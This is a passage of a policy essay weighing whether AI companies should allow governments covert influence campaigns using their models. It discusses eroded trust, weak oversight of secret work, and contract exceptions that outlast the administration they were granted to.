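Exposure also erodes trust, including trust in honest messages. People who learn that an army ran fake accounts posing as their neighbours have reason to doubt its next surrender leaflet, even when the leaflet's promises are genuine. AI companies face a similar problem, because OpenAI and Anthropic ask the public and each other to believe their reports on Russian and Chinese influence networks. If reporters traced a friendly government's fake accounts to one of their models, Russia and China would cite it whenever either company published another report.

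An accusation of lying does more damage to a democracy when it is true, and a hidden operation may still come out later, as the one in the Philippines did four years after it began. These risks remain even though, as defenders can point out, autocracies accuse democracies of lying whatever they do and many operations never come to light.

Secret work is also hard to supervise. The companies may not see how a customer uses the model, and Congress may hear of a campaign only after it has started. Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a military cannot tell enemy commanders about a surrender campaign in advance. Members of Congress with access to secret material can ask questions that the public cannot, but this helps only if the committees want to ask. A company could improve oversight by requiring the customer to keep complete records for an inspector general, the official who investigates an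 agency from within. The company would not need to read the records, so it would not learn military secrets.

The hardest objection to answer is that governments change. A company that grants an exception to a government it trusts also grants it to whoever wins the next election, under the same contract and with the same software. The DHS advertisements show that an elected government may spend public money on something close to campaigning within weeks of a vote, even when critics in both parties think the spending is illegal. People could object to that campaign, which has since ended, only because it was not secret.

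The reply is that laws outlast administrations, so the ban on secretly influencing Americans binds the next defense secretary as well as this one. But a contract that allows any lawful use will permit more whenever Congress relaxes the law or the government's lawyers interpret it more loosely. The company could instead have an exception expire when a new administration takes office, which would force it to reconsider the customer as well as the task.
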